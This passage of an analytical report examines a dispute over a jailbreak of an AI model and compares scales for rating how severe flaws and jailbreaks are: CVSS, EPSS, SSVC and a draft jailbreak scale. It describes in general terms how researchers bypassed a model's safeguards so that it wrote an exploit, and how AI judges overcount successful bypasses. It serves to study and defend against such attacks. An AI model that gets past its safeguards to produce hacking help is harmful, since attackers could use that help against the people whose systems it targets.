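The companies' other discoveries in cryptography remained secret. On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in some current cryptography. They said the weaknesses did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Anthropic and OpenAI said much the same three days later. According to Johnson (2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*), neither the government nor the companies identified the affected systems.

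Rumours spread quickly, and Soghoian collects several, including a report that somebody had broken P-256, a mathematical curve used to protect much of the internet. Cryptographers use "broken" more loosely than the public does, however. He understands that the experts who know the details are sworn to secrecy and could lose access to further information if they spoke. He wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them talk, and thinks NIST, rather than the NSA, should speak for the government.

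Officials have reason to be cautious, since details of a flaw in systems still in use could help attackers. But the government and the companies could let a few trusted experts examine the findings and publish only a conclusion. The experts could say whether they agreed that there was no immediate threat, without naming the flaw. The public would then have better evidence than the word of the companies that found the flaws and the agencies that kept them secret.

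The NSA is reportedly considering rules that would make independent assessment harder. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report based on two anonymous sources, describes a proposal to require US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry and to let the NSA see significant findings first. Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be formal requirements or how widely they would apply. One source warned that some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own results.

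At least five of the 21 cryptographers who judged the lattice attack are listed at institutions in Singapore, Switzerland, Germany and France. If the NSA applied the same requirement to outside reviewers, some of them probably couldn't take part. The government could still assemble a panel of Americans with clearances, but many of those qualified may have worked for the agencies whose judgement they would be reviewing.

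OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thinks the government is right to decide who sees code-breaking research, because its interest in encryption is unusually strong. That is a fair reason to treat cryptography as a special case, but a weaker reason to keep something like Amazon's bypass secret, which involved open-source code and a model the public could already use.

### Delay

Two weeks is quick for reviewing new mathematics but slow for an emergency. If Amazon's report had gone to a panel on 11 June and the experts had taken as long as the cryptographers did, they would have answered on 25 June, only five days before the Commerce Department lifted its controls. They could probably have been quicker, since the bypass was much simpler than a new quantum attack. Katie Moussouris published her opinion of Amazon's paper within days.

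Staff shortages could cause longer delays. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that a government check before release can only be as strong as CAISI's capacity to carry it out. If several companies finish new models in the same month, an understaffed agency must either delay some of the models or approve them after a superficial test. The agency may also have to compete with AI companies, intelligence agencies and universities for the same few specialists.

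Even a well-staffed panel couldn't have thoroughly tested a disputed bypass in the 90 minutes that officials reportedly gave Anthropic, so someone else would have had to decide whether Fable 5 stayed online during the testing.

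## Whether a severity score can settle a dispute

A panel could work faster if developers and governments had agreed beforehand how to rate a danger. Both sides would score the bypass by the same method, and the government could act only if the score was above a certain number. Anthropic and its partners began drafting such a scale for jailbreaks, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), after the June dispute. Companies and agencies have rated software vulnerabilities for much longer, using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), and software makers have often disagreed with US agencies over the scores.

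### How CVSS works

FIRST, a US non-profit that supports security response teams, maintains CVSS. Scores run from 0 to 10. A score up to 3.9 is Low, from 4.0 Medium, from 7.0 High and from 9.0 Critical. Version 4.0 came out in 2023, but many organisations still use version 3.1, whose arithmetic is easier to follow.

A rater using version 3.1 answers eight questions about a vulnerability, and most of the answers have a fixed weight.

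| Question | Answers and weights |
|---|---|
| Attack vector: from where can an attacker reach the flaw? | Network 0.85; adjacent network 0.62; local 0.55; physical contact 0.2 |
| Attack complexity: does success depend on conditions the attacker can't control? | Low 0.77; high 0.44 |
| Privileges required: what access must the attacker already have? | None 0.85; low 0.62; high 0.27 |
| User interaction: must somebody else do something, such as open a file? | None 0.85; required 0.62 |
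| Scope: can the damage cross into a system under separate security control? | Unchanged or changed (this selects the formula) |
| Confidentiality, integrity and availability (three questions): how badly does the attack expose data, alter data or interrupt service? | High 0.56; low 0.22; none 0 |

If the scope is unchanged, the base score comes from three steps:

- Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − confidentiality) × (1 − integrity) × (1 − availability)]
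- Exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction
- Base score = impact + exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10 (or 0 if there is no impact)

Suppose a flaw in a mail server lets anyone on the internet take over the server completely, without a password and without anybody clicking on anything. The impact score is 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³), or 5.873. The exploitability score is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 3.887. They add up to 9.760, which rounds up to 9.8, so the flaw is rated Critical.

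The company that makes the server then objects that the attack works only during a brief moment that the attacker can't predict. A rater who accepts this changes attack complexity from low to high. Exploitability falls to 2.221, the total to 8.094 and the score to 8.1, which lowers the flaw from Critical to High. A second rater agrees about the timing but thinks the damage could spread to a system under separate control. Under version 3.1's longer formula for a changed scope, the flaw scores 9.0 and is Critical again. All three ratings assume that the attacker gains complete control of the server.

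The base score also leaves out much of what people mean by danger. Raters assume that the attacker has already found the flaw and that the target is configured in a way that makes it vulnerable. They don't consider how many people use the software or whether lives depend on it. Optional scores can adjust the result for factors such as a new patch or a particular organisation's defences. FIRST presents CVSS as a measure of severity and expects organisations to weigh other factors before deciding what to fix.

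Version 4.0 was meant to make the questions clearer. Radical Notion's *CVSS 4.0 vs 3.1* lists the main changes. Raters now record harm to the flawed system and harm to other systems separately, instead of answering a question about scope. They also answer a new question about what the attack requires of its target, and they distinguish passive from active user interaction. Scores now come from a method that groups similar combinations of answers, instead of from a formula.

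According to FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), the score is based on the highest severity for current threats and local conditions until someone supplies better information. In a dispute, a developer who wants a lower score therefore has to provide the evidence for it.

### Where the weights come from

The CVSS formula assigns 0.77 to "low" and 0.44 to "high", but nothing in those words implies these numbers. In 2018 Spring and colleagues at CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, objected that the formula was not "empirically or theoretically justified". *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) summarises this critique. Spring and colleagues also complained that companies treat the base score as a measure of risk.

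FIRST's explanation of the weights partly confirms the objection. A working group described real vulnerabilities using the CVSS answers and sorted them into severity bands. It then worked with the accounting firm Deloitte & Touche to adjust the formula until the scores roughly matched the bands. The group tolerated errors of up to half a point, so a combination it considered High can score as much as 9.3, which is Critical. The score therefore summarizes the opinions of one group of specialists and doesn't measure a physical quantity.

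An arbitrary scoring formula is a serious problem for a company deciding which of 500 flaws to fix first. It is a smaller problem for two parties in a dispute, who can use one as long as they both accept it in advance. But they also need to agree on the answers that go into the formula, and CVSS raters often disagree about those.

### Raters who disagree with themselves

Wunder and colleagues asked 196 people who used CVSS in their work to each rate four of eight vulnerabilities from short descriptions. For a Chrome flaw that could be attacked through a web page, about 70 percent of raters classed the attacker's access as network and 30 percent as local. One participant wrote that asking ten people about scope gets you "10 coin tosses", and raters split roughly 60 to 40 on scope for every flaw for which the researchers compared their answers.

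Some of these questions had official answers. In one case, an attacker stored a malicious script on a website, and the script ran in every visitor's browser. FIRST's published examples count the visit as user interaction, but only 58 percent of raters did. About 30 percent of participants had never read the official documents. Participants who used the documents at work gave more correct answers, while years of experience with CVSS made no difference.

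Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of the same flaws again from unchanged descriptions, and 68 percent of them changed the severity band of at least one. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 fell in a different band.

These figures probably exaggerate how unreliable ordinary ratings are. The researchers asked experienced raters which questions caused arguments, then chose common flaws that raised those questions. A random selection of flaws would likely have produced more agreement. The second survey also relied on volunteers. Most participants still considered CVSS useful, and several valued it for explaining severity to customers.

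Nobody in the survey gained anything from a high or low score, yet one participant started with the rating they wanted and chose "physical" as the attack vector to force a minor weakness into the Low band. A developer about to lose a product, or an official who had already announced a threat, would have a much stronger reason to work backwards in this way.

### Software makers and the national database

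The US government keeps a public record of how its ratings differ from those of software companies. NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which includes every flaw on the main public list, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Until 2026, NIST's policy was to add its own CVSS score even if the organisation that submitted the flaw had already scored it. NIST also audited those organisations by comparing their answers with its own.

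NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Patchstack as of 01/23/2026* (2026) shows that the security company Patchstack agreed with NIST on 248 of 320 answers, or 77.5 percent, with eight answers for each of 40 flaws. The figure was 78.9 percent in NVD's September 2025 audit of Trend Micro and 66.3 percent in its November 2025 audit of HCL Software. CERT/CC, where Spring and colleagues wrote their critique, reached 83.8 percent in a February 2023 audit. NIST reserved its top grade for organisations that matched it at least 95 percent of the time.

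Two sides can agree on three answers in four and still reach very different scores. For one flaw, Patchstack and NIST gave the same first five answers. Patchstack rated the effect on confidentiality as none and on integrity and availability as low, for a score of 6.5, or Medium. NIST rated confidentiality and integrity as high and also disagreed on availability. Whatever its availability rating, NIST's answers give at least 9.1, or Critical. NIST said it gave the two high ratings because the description listed no "limiting factors", so it counted missing information as a sign of severe harm.

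NIST didn't always choose the harsher answer. In one of CERT/CC's cases, it judged the attack easier than CERT/CC had but the loss of confidentiality smaller. The audits also use NIST's answers as the standard, so a company with a low percentage wasn't necessarily wrong. Holm and Afridi found a similar gap in an earlier study, which Wunder and colleagues describe. The 384 participants' severity ratings differed from the NVD's in 38 percent of cases.

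### curl against the agencies

The disputes over curl most closely resemble the one between Anthropic and the Commerce Department. curl is a free tool and software library for transferring data over the internet, with more than 20 billion installations. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has blogged about several fights with government raters. He is an angry party to them, but he quotes the agencies' replies at length.

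The curl team stopped using CVSS years ago. Its members discuss each flaw, consider how common the vulnerable set-up is, and choose one of four levels from Low to Critical. In *NVD makes up vulnerability severity levels* (2023), Stenberg complained that the NVD had given 9.8 to a flaw his team considered Medium. The team chose Medium partly because an attacker would have very little time to exploit the flaw. The same kind of judgement lowered the mail server's score from 9.8 to 8.1. Stenberg could contest a score through a free-text form.

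Three later disputes led to corrections:

| Vulnerability | curl's view | First official score | Final score | Time from complaint to final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2023-27536 | Low | 9.8 (NVD) | 5.9 | About two weeks at most |
| CVE-2020-19909 | Not a vulnerability | 9.8 (NVD) | 3.3 | 11 days at most |
| CVE-2024-11053 | Low | 9.1 (CISA) | 3.4 | About two and a half hours |

The first flaw could cause curl to reuse a connection with the wrong access rights. Stenberg noticed the NVD's score at the end of May 2023 and complained by email. The NVD cut the score to 7.2 (Stenberg, 2023, *NVD damage continued*). He then argued that the ratings for attack complexity and required privileges should also change, which would have lowered the score to 4.4.

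The NVD accepted one change, and the score fell to 5.9. Given the scoring formula, this must have been the change to attack complexity. Before accepting the other, the NVD wanted Stenberg to publish his explanation. He called this ridiculous, since curl's source code was already public and he had written much of it. But the request was reasonable, because a rater who accepts a developer's private assurance can't show anyone else why the score changed, and few outsiders could work out the reason from 160,000 lines of code.

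The second case began with a 2019 bug in curl. If a user told curl to wait an extremely long time before retrying a failed transfer, the number became too large for the program to store, and curl retried much sooner. Stenberg's team fixed the bug and decided it was not a security threat. Four years later, an anonymous person had it listed as a vulnerability, and the NVD scored it 9.8, as Stenberg (2023) describes in *CVE-2020-19909 is everything that is wrong with CVEs*.

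Stenberg objected the evening he found out. The NVD replied that when information is lacking, "the NVD policy is to represent the worst-case scenario", to avoid understating a danger (quoted in Stenberg 2023, *Bogus CVE follow-ups*). It then lowered the score to 3.3, citing Reddit discussions in which, as far as Stenberg knew, none of curl's main developers had taken part.

By December 2024, CISA had taken over scoring flaws that arrived without a CVSS score. It gave one curl flaw a 9.1 on 11 December, and by that Sunday several websites were reporting a critical danger. Stenberg proposed 5.3 on the public site where CISA keeps its ratings, and CISA cut the score to 3.4 the same day without explaining why. His message to curl's mailing list the next morning, *The CVE-2024-11053 Sunday shenanigans* (Stenberg, 2024), puts the proposal at 15:42 and the cut at 18:13. A later blog post says the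 wait was less than 90 minutes, but the message is probably more accurate.

In all three cases, the agency assigned the first score without consulting the people who knew the software best, then decided whether to change it, with no independent review of the disagreement. The corrections were large, which suggests that the first scores were poor. They also came fairly quickly, though Stenberg doubted that many of the websites would correct their stories.

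Stenberg can still be wrong when he is confident that a flaw is harmless. A reader of his blog reminded him that in 2016 he had criticised the software company Red Hat for rating a flaw as only moderate, even though attackers could use it as one step towards complete control of a machine. He had concluded from that case that a seemingly harmless flaw can become part of a serious attack. Developers know how their software works, but an attacker may use it in a way they never considered.

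A mistaken score also harms some people more than others. In *CVSS is dead to us* (2025), Stenberg points out that a false alarm sends worried users to the curl project, not to CISA. Some customers have contracts that require them to deal with high-scoring flaws within a set number of days. Others have deleted curl from their computers and broken something else. Still, none of the scores prevented anyone from using curl, whereas the Commerce Department's order took Fable 5 offline. Anyone could also read curl's code and check who was right.

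### Recording a dispute without settling it

Stenberg also asked MITRE, which maintains the CVE list, to remove the 2019 bug from it. MITRE refused. curl's *Bogus report filed by anonymous* (2023) reproduces MITRE's reasons: people had "multiple perspectives" on whether the entry was useful, and the bug could in principle disrupt a service by making curl retry too often. MITRE marked the entry "DISPUTED" and added a note with the competing views.

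This modest procedure is useful because someone who looks up the flaw learns that its existence is contested and why. But the NVD keeps showing the flaw unless MITRE rejects the entry. Many companies also use automated scanners that raise an alarm whenever a score passes a threshold, regardless of any written note.

An entry can also stay marked as disputed after the disagreement ends. A developer of another library commented under one of Stenberg's posts that two supposed vulnerabilities in that library affected only test code. The person who had reported them accepted this and said he had withdrawn the reports, but according to the developer, the entries were still marked as disputed a year later.

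On 15 April NIST (2026) announced that it would no longer routinely add its own severity score when the organisation submitting a flaw had already provided one, so the submitter's score now stands by default. Anyone can request a separate score by email. NIST made the change because submissions had grown by 263 percent between 2020 and 2025, and it couldn't clear its backlog even after analysing a record of nearly 42,000 flaws in 2025. It now gives priority to flaws that attackers are known to exploit and to those in federal systems or critical software, according to eSecurity Planet's *NIST Scales Back Vulnerability Scoring in 2026 as CVE Volume Surges* (2026).

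For many flaws, the software maker's own score now stands unless somebody complains. NIST made this change to save work, not because it had found software makers to be better judges. A government that planned to score every jailbreak itself could face the same staff shortage.

### Scores and real attacks

Even a score that both sides accepted might do little to predict whether attackers will use a flaw. Luca Allodi and Fabio Massacci compared exploited flaws with similar unexploited ones and found that CVSS severity scores were only weakly related to exploitation.

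*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) tested severity scores on 600 vulnerabilities that Microsoft disclosed between April and July 2024. Thirteen of them were in CISA's catalogue of flaws known to have been exploited. Twelve of the 13 had a CVSS score of at least 7 (High or Critical), but so did more than half of all 600. A company that fixed every flaw with a score that high would have fixed nearly all the flaws in the catalogue, along with hundreds that weren't in it.

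The researchers argue that all 13 should have scored above 9. This seems inconsistent with their warning against confusing severity with the likelihood of an attack. Attackers may well exploit a flaw that does only moderate damage, and a base score of 6 for such a flaw wouldn't be a mistake.

Koscinski and colleagues also compared CVSS with three other systems and found almost no agreement. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was between −0.01 and 0.03 for every pair of systems. This is partly due to the method. The researchers divided each scale into equal bands, and one system gives nearly every flaw a very low number, so its band would rarely match the CVSS band, even for a flaw that both ranked near the top. When they compared rankings instead, they found some weak to moderate relationships, but only five flaws appeared in the top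 100 of all four systems.

The systems differ because they were designed to answer different questions. CVSS rates how bad a successful attack would be. Two of the others are meant to avoid its weaknesses. EPSS estimates how likely an attack is, and SSVC recommends what to do.

### Predicting exploitation

FIRST also publishes the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the probability that someone will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. FIRST calculates it daily with machine learning, using information such as the flaw's age, the software's maker, online discussion and any published exploit code. EPSS doesn't estimate how much damage an attack would do.

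Koscinski and colleagues checked EPSS against all 1,226 flaws then in CISA's catalogue, using monthly scores from before each flaw was added. Only 244, or 19.9 percent, had ever reached a probability of 50 percent, so anyone who waited for a score that high would have missed most of them. Another 275 had no score before CISA listed them.

But this doesn't show that the probabilities were wrong. Suppose EPSS gives 1,000 flaws a 2 percent chance each, and attackers exploit 20 of them. The forecast is exactly right, even though none of the 20 has a high score. To test EPSS properly, the researchers would have needed to count the flaws with similar scores that nobody exploited. Monthly snapshots could also have missed a sharp rise just before a flaw entered the catalogue.

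Forecasts are useful between parties who distrust each other because anyone can later compare them with what happened. Over time, the records would show whether officials regularly predicted attacks that never came, or a developer regularly failed to predict attacks that did. A particular EPSS score would be hard to challenge, though, because FIRST doesn't release the model or the data behind it. EPSS is also trained on a long history of software flaws, and there is no comparable history of attacks that used jailbroken models. Restricting an AI model would make forecasts even harder to check, since officials could claim that the restriction had prevented the attack they predicted.

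### Replacing the number with a decision

Spring and colleagues responded to the problems they saw in CVSS by developing Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which has no formula. Users follow a decision tree, a series of questions in which the answers lead to a recommended action. CISA's version has four questions:

- Is anyone exploiting the flaw, or has anyone published a way to do so?
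- Would an attacker gain partial or total control of the software?
- Can an attacker automate the early steps of the attack?
- How much do essential work and people's well-being depend on the affected system?

The answers lead to one of four labels. "Track" means fixing the flaw on the normal schedule, and "Track*" means also watching it more closely. "Attend" means involving supervisors and fixing it sooner. "Act" means involving the organisation's leaders and fixing it as soon as possible.

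Two organisations can correctly give the same flaw different labels. In the invented Heron case, forty waterworks were still running the unpatched file-transfer program. A museum might use the same program to exchange exhibition photographs. The waterworks may need to act at once, while the museum can wait for its next update. A single CVSS base score can't express this difference.

An SSVC result can depend heavily on how important the affected system is to its user. Koscinski and colleagues didn't know this for each user, so they calculated results for low, medium and high importance. All 13 exploited flaws received the most urgent label when importance was set to high, but none did when it was set to low, and five then received the least urgent label.

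This is sensible for an organisation deciding about its own systems. In a dispute between a developer and a government, however, the two sides would be answering on behalf of the whole public, and they might have different information. Officials may know which waterworks are exposed but be unwilling to say. The developer could then agree with them on three of the four questions and still be unable to check their answer to the fourth, which decided the outcome.

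### When the two sides want different answers

The most useful part of CVSS in a dispute may be the list of answers behind the score. FIRST requires anyone who publishes a score to publish that list too. Stenberg hated CVSS, but he could see the NVD's answers, so he could object to two of them and give his reasons. The NVD then accepted one objection and specified what it needed for the other. In June, Anthropic had no similar list of the government's reasons to reply to.

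Some of the answers are facts that a test can settle. If a developer claims that an attack works only one time in a hundred, a neutral tester can try it a thousand times. Other answers, such as those about scope, depend on definitions, and the parties can reduce these disagreements by working through examples before a real case comes up. Wunder and colleagues' results suggest that the parties would also have to make sure the raters read them.

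No severity scale can provide a neutral assumption to use when information is missing. The NVD assumes the worst, which protects the public if the flaw is serious but can produce a Critical rating just because little is known. If raters assumed the best, a developer would gain by revealing as little as possible. Officials who thought Amazon's bypass might lead to something worse could honestly use the same scale and get a very different score from a company that counted only what the researchers had actually obtained.

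A threshold with legal consequences would also give both sides more reason to choose answers for the score they produce. Stenberg disliked working with CVSS, yet even he looked for answers that would produce an acceptable number. He proposed 5.3 to CISA because that was a score he "could get the calculator to tell" him. If a government could restrict a model at 9.0 but not at 8.9, both sides would concentrate on whichever answer was easiest to change. For a model like Fable 5, that would probably be how much it adds to the tools attackers already have.

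## Whether danger should be measured against what is already available

Even a perfect severity scale might not have settled the June dispute, because Anthropic and the administration disagreed about whether other tools mattered. Anthropic judged Amazon's bypass by what it added to the tools attackers already had, while officials judged it by how powerful the model behind the safeguards was.

### Two rules

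Under Anthropic's rule, a jailbreak is dangerous to the extent that it lets attackers do something they couldn't do as well with other available tools. As those tools improve, the same jailbreak becomes less dangerous.

The administration never published its rule, but officials' remarks to Axios imply one with two parts. The first is that a model is dangerous once its hacking ability reaches Mythos's level, whatever other models can do. The second is that a bypass is dangerous if it opens up a model at or above that level, even if the person who finds it gets little out of it. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* summarises the government's concern similarly.

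Suppose someone bypasses a Mythos-level model's safeguards and gets it to find a flaw in a web form that a free scanner can also find. The bypass would be harmless under Anthropic's rule, because an attacker could have used the scanner, but serious under the officials' rule, because somebody has found a gap in the safeguards of a model they want to contain.

The rules can also conflict in the opposite direction. A much weaker model might be the only one that understands the software in a particular brand of water pump. Jailbreaking it would give attackers an ability they couldn't get from other models, even though the model would fall below the officials' threshold.

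Developers also use fixed levels. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), developers' safety policies set capability thresholds and call for extra safeguards if a model crosses one and could otherwise enable serious harm. The Forum is an industry body whose members have all published such policies covering advanced cyber threats.

Anthropic's filters use both approaches. Anthropic compares Fable 5 with other models when deciding which vulnerabilities to let it find, but wants it to refuse to write any exploit, even one that an older model could write. Fable 5 wrote an exploit in Amazon's test, so the safeguards failed by the second standard, though Anthropic could still argue that the exploit added no danger beyond what was already available.

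### Anthropic's retest

That argument rests on tests that Anthropic ran itself. Anthropic reported that many less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. It also said that every model it tested could reproduce the one exploit demonstration, including those three, GPT-5.4, and four older or smaller Claude models, down to Haiku 4.5.

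Anthropic did not name Haiku 4.5 among the models that found the flaws. The smaller models may have managed to exploit the flaw only because someone had already pointed it out.

Kimi K2.7 is the most important comparison. The US government could have restricted GPT-5.5 along with Fable 5, but it had no practical way to take a Chinese company's model away from attackers abroad.

The result is believable because Amazon's researchers used known flaws and flaws they had planted, and the security specialists who signed the open letter also thought other models could do this work.

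Still, Anthropic's announcement doesn't report how many attempts each model needed or how many false alarms it raised. In the invented Heron case, false alarms were the main reason to doubt that the older models were as useful. No outside body appears to have published a repeat of Anthropic's comparison. CAISI did test Fable 5's safeguards, but that is a separate issue.

The retest also covers only what Amazon's researchers asked Fable 5 to do. Easy flaws can't separate a strong model from a weak one, because both can find them. To find out whether the technique could unlock Mythos's special abilities, a tester would have to try it on code with flaws that only Mythos can find. If the jailbroken Fable 5 found them, the bypass would be serious under both rules. Anthropic may have run such a test, but it described only the comparison with Amazon's results. That comparison supports the claim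 that the bypass had not yet given anyone something new, but it can't establish that the bypass never would.

### How the CJS scale works

Anthropic built its rule into the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it published as an early draft in July. A rater scores a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | Question | What affects the score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | The top score of 4 is for expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
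| Breadth | On how many targets, tasks or types of attack does it work? | A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0 |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill with AI models does it take to turn the technique into an attack? | A technique that works on the first or second try scores high |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | A public technique gets full marks; one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores 0 |

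The rater adds up the scores and converts the total into one of five levels: None (CJS-0), Low (CJS-1), Medium (CJS-2), High (CJS-3) or Critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

If the capability gain is zero, the scoring ends and the jailbreak is CJS-0. According to *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026), for the gain to be zero, a publicly available tool must produce an equivalent result in a reasonable time, without extra help from an expert. It must also use an equivalent harness, which is the software that gives a model its tools and guides it through a task.

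The total also sets a minimum level, and raters may choose a higher one if they think the scores understate the danger. Anthropic says they might do so if a narrow jailbreak has produced one extremely dangerous result, such as the discovery of a new critical flaw in widely used software, if the developer has no way to fix the problem soon, or if attackers may be able to combine the jailbreak with another one.

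### Log4Shell and the Amazon finding

Anthropic's Log4Shell example shows how a rating depends on the baseline. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw in December 2021, the capability gain would have been above zero, so the rater would have gone on to the other three axes. The rater could also have raised the final level, because Log4Shell was then a new critical flaw in widely used software.

If a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell today, the gain is zero and the rating is CJS-0. An attacker could still use the flaw against an unpatched server, but would not need the jailbroken model to find it.

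By Anthropic's test results, the Amazon finding also scores zero for capability gain, which makes it CJS-0. An official who doubted the retest might score that axis 1 instead. The official would then have to score the other axes, and the total could rise quickly. The technique found several flaws, so it would probably get some points for breadth. It needed little skill with AI models, although Fortune reported that the researchers turned the output into test scripts by hand.

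The jailbreak's discoverability score could have changed within days. Few people knew of the technique on 11 June, but Katie Moussouris had described it publicly by 15 June. Public debate about whether a jailbreak is dangerous can raise its severity score, which is reasonable because more attackers then know how to use it.

Moussouris's belief that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour might also count towards a higher rating, because Anthropic treats the lack of a quick fix as one reason to raise a rating. But if a zero for capability gain ends the scoring, a rater could not use that reason here. The rating therefore depends mostly on whether capability gain is scored 0 or 1.

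### Problems with the draft

Anthropic wrote the scale just after a dispute it would have won under that scale. That is a good reason to check the draft carefully, but the rule doesn't always favour Anthropic. The company describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model, so a jailbreak that reached those abilities would score higher than a similar jailbreak of a weaker rival model.

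Who assigns the scores matters more, and the draft doesn't name an independent rater. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many developers before release. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, he complains that developers dispute the severity of jailbreaks reported to them and decide alone when to update their safeguards. A developer that rates its own model can give a zero for capability gain at the start, so the ban on lowering a rating does little to restrain it.

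Another problem with adding up the scores is that, as with CVSS, nothing shows that a point on one axis is worth the same as a point on another. Suppose one jailbreak gives attackers expert-level abilities but works on a single vulnerability, takes great skill to use and is known only to a trusted researcher. It scores 4, 0, 0 and 0. Another scores 1 on every axis. Both total 4, although most people would worry much more about the first if it leaked. Raters can raise the first jailbreak's level to correct for this, but that relies on their own judgement, which the scale was supposed to make less necessary.

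Anthropic called the text an early draft and invited criticism. In November the Frontier Model Forum proposed a jailbreak rating system modelled on CVSS. It grades how much capability a jailbreak adds, its scope and how easy it is to deploy (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*). The system closely resembles CJS, but it is unclear whether the Forum meant to revise Anthropic's draft or replace it. No government appears to have adopted either scale. A scale backed by many developers would depend less on Anthropic's interests, though developers as a group would still benefit from low ratings.

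### How quickly other models catch up

If other models soon match a new one, restricting it gains little time. The best evidence on whether this happens comes from a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, in which models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

According to Riegler and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, and 100 days later Moonshot announced Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights by the end of July. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports Kimi K3's results on what appears to be the same test. The results come from a joint assessment that the British institute and CAISI published even though US officials had reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing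 evaluations.

| July 2026 assessment | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Average progress through the 32-step attack | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 for the strongest |
| Software flaws, out of 41, for which the model built an exploit that could run any code | 0 | 20 on average for the most capable |

The first two rows suggest that an open-weight model came close to Mythos Preview's April result in just over three months. The third suggests that the hardest exploits were still far beyond it. How long a restriction remains useful therefore depends on which ability worries officials. For the simple flaws in Amazon's report, other models had already caught up before the order.

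The testers had switched off some of the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so an ordinary customer would have got less from them. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. For a criminal without a jailbreak, the practical gap between the closed models and Kimi K3 may therefore have been smaller than the gap in the table. The simulated company was also weakly defended, and the figures are already old for such a fast-moving field.

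A cheaper model can also make up for lower ability by trying more often. *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) describes tests by XBOW, a company that uses AI to look for security flaws. Six months earlier, mid-range models had tended to get lost on long, complicated tasks. By August they could finish many of them and were cheap enough to run repeatedly. XBOW's head of AI, Albert Ziegler, thinks repeated runs can let them overtake a more expensive model. A fair comparison should give each model the same budget, because a criminal is likely to care more about the cost of a successful attack than about which model does best on the first try.

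### The model or the system around it

A model's results also depend on the harness, the software built around it. Riegler and colleagues tested this with a very small model that runs on consumer hardware. They planted nine weaknesses in a program and gave the model a set of hand-built tools for finding and confirming flaws. The complete system found all nine. Without the hand-built tools, the model found none that the researchers could confirm by crashing the program, and it pointed to the right line of code for only two.

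The researchers conclude that hacking ability is a property of the model, the surrounding system and the test method together. Their experiment shows that a tester can easily credit a model with work that other software did. It used a single target and tools the researchers had built themselves, so it doesn't show that a tiny model could match Mythos on unfamiliar software.

The effect also appears in larger models. Johnson reports an Anthropic experiment in which AI agents searched 15 open-source projects for vulnerabilities. Agents working separately found 21, while a group that shared information found 266. The group processed about four times as much text, but that probably doesn't explain all of the nearly thirteenfold difference. However, the separate agents were told to search the projects' core directories, so they and the group may not have examined the same code.

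Riegler and colleagues also cite AgentFlow, a study in which an open-weight model with an automatically improved harness found ten previously unknown flaws in a widely used web browser. This took seven days on 192 specialised processors, which a state could easily afford but a small-time criminal could not.

These results make both rules harder to apply. Under Anthropic's rule, a developer could make a jailbreak look harmless by giving the older models an excellent harness, and an official could make it look dangerous by giving them a poor one. The requirement for an equivalent harness helps, but an attacker may have a better harness than either tester. Under the officials' rule, a model could stay below the threshold in the government's test but exceed it a month later because somebody built a better harness.

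Riegler and colleagues also found that an AI judge can overcount successful bypasses. They had a group of small models attack the safeguards of Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model, 225 times, and an AI judge counted 40 percent of the attempts as successful. One of the researchers read every response the judge had counted and found nothing that would help someone cause harm. Many were refusals or harmless reinterpretations of the request that the judge had mistaken for cooperation.

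Only one person did this check, and automated graders using a stricter scoring guide rated between about 2 and 12 percent of the Claude responses as harmful, still well below the first judge's figure. Officials who hear that somebody has bypassed a model's safeguards should ask to see what the model produced.

### A baseline that keeps rising

Anthropic's rule has a more serious weakness when people apply it to one model after another. If the rule allows each model to be about as dangerous as the last, the total danger can grow a great deal without any single release seeming important.

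A rule that compares each new model only with the one before it could miss a large increase in ability spread over several models. Woodward and Rogoyski cite figures from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre showing that, over 18 months, the best public models went from making almost no progress on a simulated attack on a company to completing more than half of it. The best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps as the best model 18 months earlier. If that growth had been spread evenly over six successive models, each would have completed about 35 percent more steps than the one before, and a rule triggered only by improvements of 50 percent or more would not have applied to any of them.

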